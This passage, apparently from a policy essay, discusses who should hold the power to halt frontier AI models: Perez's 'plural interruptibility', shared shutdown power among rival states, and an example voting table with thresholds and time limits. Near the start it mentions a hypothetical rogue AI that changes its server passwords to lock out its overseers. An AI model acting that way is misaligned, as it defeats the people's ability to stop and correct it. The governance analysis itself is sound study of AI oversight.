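The best reply is that coups are rare and accidents are not, so a rule that slows every halt to guard against a seizure of power may do more harm than it prevents. This is persuasive for a one-day halt, which gives nobody a lasting advantage. It is much less persuasive for a halt of months or for restoring access to only some parties, because there is time to ask a court and exclusive access would begin to matter.

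### Perez's plan to spread the means of stopping

The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with a rogue AI that changes the passwords on its servers and locks out the people in charge, then dismisses the scenario as science fiction. If it did happen, a switch inside the developer's software would be useless, but the companies supplying the servers and electricity could still act.

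Perez proposes "plural interruptibility", under which every party that controls a site where a system can be stopped would have to maintain the means of stopping it there and use them when ordered. His temporary emergency orders could go to cloud companies, model-hosting services and the gateways that carry an agent's requests. A plan agreed before the system went into use would bind all these parties.

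He doesn't expect this to be easy. An agency with power over every site would have to keep in touch with each operator, put the steps in the right order and confirm that each stop had worked. Dividing the power among agencies makes that harder. The June 2026 executive order on AI gave security tasks to five officials without naming a leader, and none of the five was involved when Commerce had two models taken down the same month.

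Voluntary cooperation is the main alternative. Perez illustrates its limits with the Conficker worm, which began spreading between computers in November 2008. Antivirus firms, internet registries and service providers worked together to contain it, but one participant said afterwards that the group couldn't force its members to do anything, because they would have left.

Perez gives many parties the means to stop a system, but one agency still decides whether to do so. The cloud company must obey a valid order and has no vote, so this is still single-holder control. Perez relies on written reasons, expiry dates and prompt review to restrain the agency. These safeguards would have caught several faults of the June order, which came with no public evidence and no end date. They would be less effective against an agency whose leaders wanted a halt for political reasons and needed it to last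 only a few days, such as the week before an election.

Perez also plans for the case where every stop fails. The law could require a delay before some actions become final, so that a bank holds a transfer temporarily or a deleted file remains recoverable. Equipment controlled by an agent would have a marked manual switch that anyone present could use without a password. These measures need no vote, and they reduce the harm if those with the power to halt an agent take an extra hour.

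### Would rival states accept a switch that others can use?

A frontier model in one country can harm people in another, so some proposals give several governments a say. One from 2024, summarised on Slashdot, would combine renewable chip licences with a rule that several parties must approve risky training before it can run at full scale. Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that an "off-switch" should mean the technical, legal and institutional ability to agree on limits and enforce them. He conceded that the political will for this doesn't exist, according to the record on openparliament.ca.

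Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips with one another and deny them to adversaries. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, so none could shut down another's model. States outside the coalition would have a strong incentive to build their own chips, which no member could switch off either.

When rivals share the power to shut down AI systems, any threshold for agreement either lets a state lose its AI against its will or lets that state block a shutdown. Suppose three blocs of countries share this power. If any two can halt AI systems in the third, each bloc has to trust the other two not to combine against it, perhaps during a war. If a halt also needs the consent of the bloc where the systems run, nobody can stop a bloc that is determined to keep a dangerous system running. A state that relies on AI for its defence will insist on this consent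 rule, which makes the shutdown power useless in the case its rivals fear most.

Mutual vulnerability might soften this. If every bloc depended on chips from the same licensing scheme, each could retaliate against a hostile halt, so none would start one lightly. But this is stable only while all of them depend on the chips about equally. A bloc that had fallen behind would lose little from a general shutdown and might welcome one. The R Street Institute already sees the June order as encouraging countries to develop their own AI or find other suppliers, even though it came from a government friendly to many of the affected users.

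States might more readily accept a joint veto over new training runs, because blocking a run that hasn't begun would not take away software that hospitals already use or disarm any state. Each state would still have to let others verify what its data centres were doing. For models already in use, rivals seem likely to agree, at most, that each will keep its own off switch, use it in defined emergencies and tell the others when it has done so.

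### One possible allocation

Here is an example allocation for a hypothetical frontier model that its developer runs on a cloud company's servers. The developer, a public safety agency, and an independent evaluator with staff inside the developer vote on whether to halt the whole model. A judge joins them if the halt lasts more than a day.

| Action | Who may approve it | Threshold | Time limit |
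|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend one account | The developer's automated monitor or its staff | One | One hour for the monitor; three days for staff, unless the evaluator agrees to more |
| Halt the model | Developer, agency, evaluator | Two of three | 24 hours, after which the model resumes |
| Extend the halt | The same three, and a judge | Two of three, plus the judge | A new hearing every 14 days; the model stays off in between |
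| Restore access after an extended halt | Developer, agency, evaluator | Two of three, on evidence of a repair | For the first month, new credentials last seven days at a time |

Customers have no vote, but any customer may stop its own use of the model. If a customer presents credible evidence, the three holders must vote within an hour. The cloud company carries out valid orders and confirms that the model has stopped. Hospitals and other essential services keep access to an older version. A halt also covers the government's copies unless the judge allows an exception. If the holders refuse to restore access, the developer can ask the judge to order it at the next hearing.

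Suppose that at 2 a.m. the monitor finds one customer's agents breaking into a power company's computers. It suspends the account, and the developer's staff extend the suspension. At 3 a.m. the same attack comes from forty other accounts. The agency wants to halt the model, but the developer says it can block the accounts one by one. The evaluator sides with the agency, and the model stops at 3:30. Unless a judge approves an extension within 24 hours, the model comes back online.

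The developer can still halt its own model without the others' approval. The threshold matters when someone else wants a halt and the developer doesn't, and the allocation is weakest in that case. Whenever the developer and the agency disagree, the evaluator decides. On the earlier assumption that each holder approves nine justified halts in ten, the two-of-three rule misses 2.8% of them. If the developer always refuses to halt its own product, both of the others must approve, and the rule misses 19%.

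The evaluator is also the smallest of the three and the easiest to pressure. Its knowledge depends on access that the developer can restrict, and its licence to operate could depend on a government that wants a particular answer. A company or agency that wanted to control the outcome would need to win over only a few people. A panel of three evaluators, chosen by lot from a larger pool, would be harder to capture, but it would require enough qualified organisations to fill the pool, each with someone on call at all hours.
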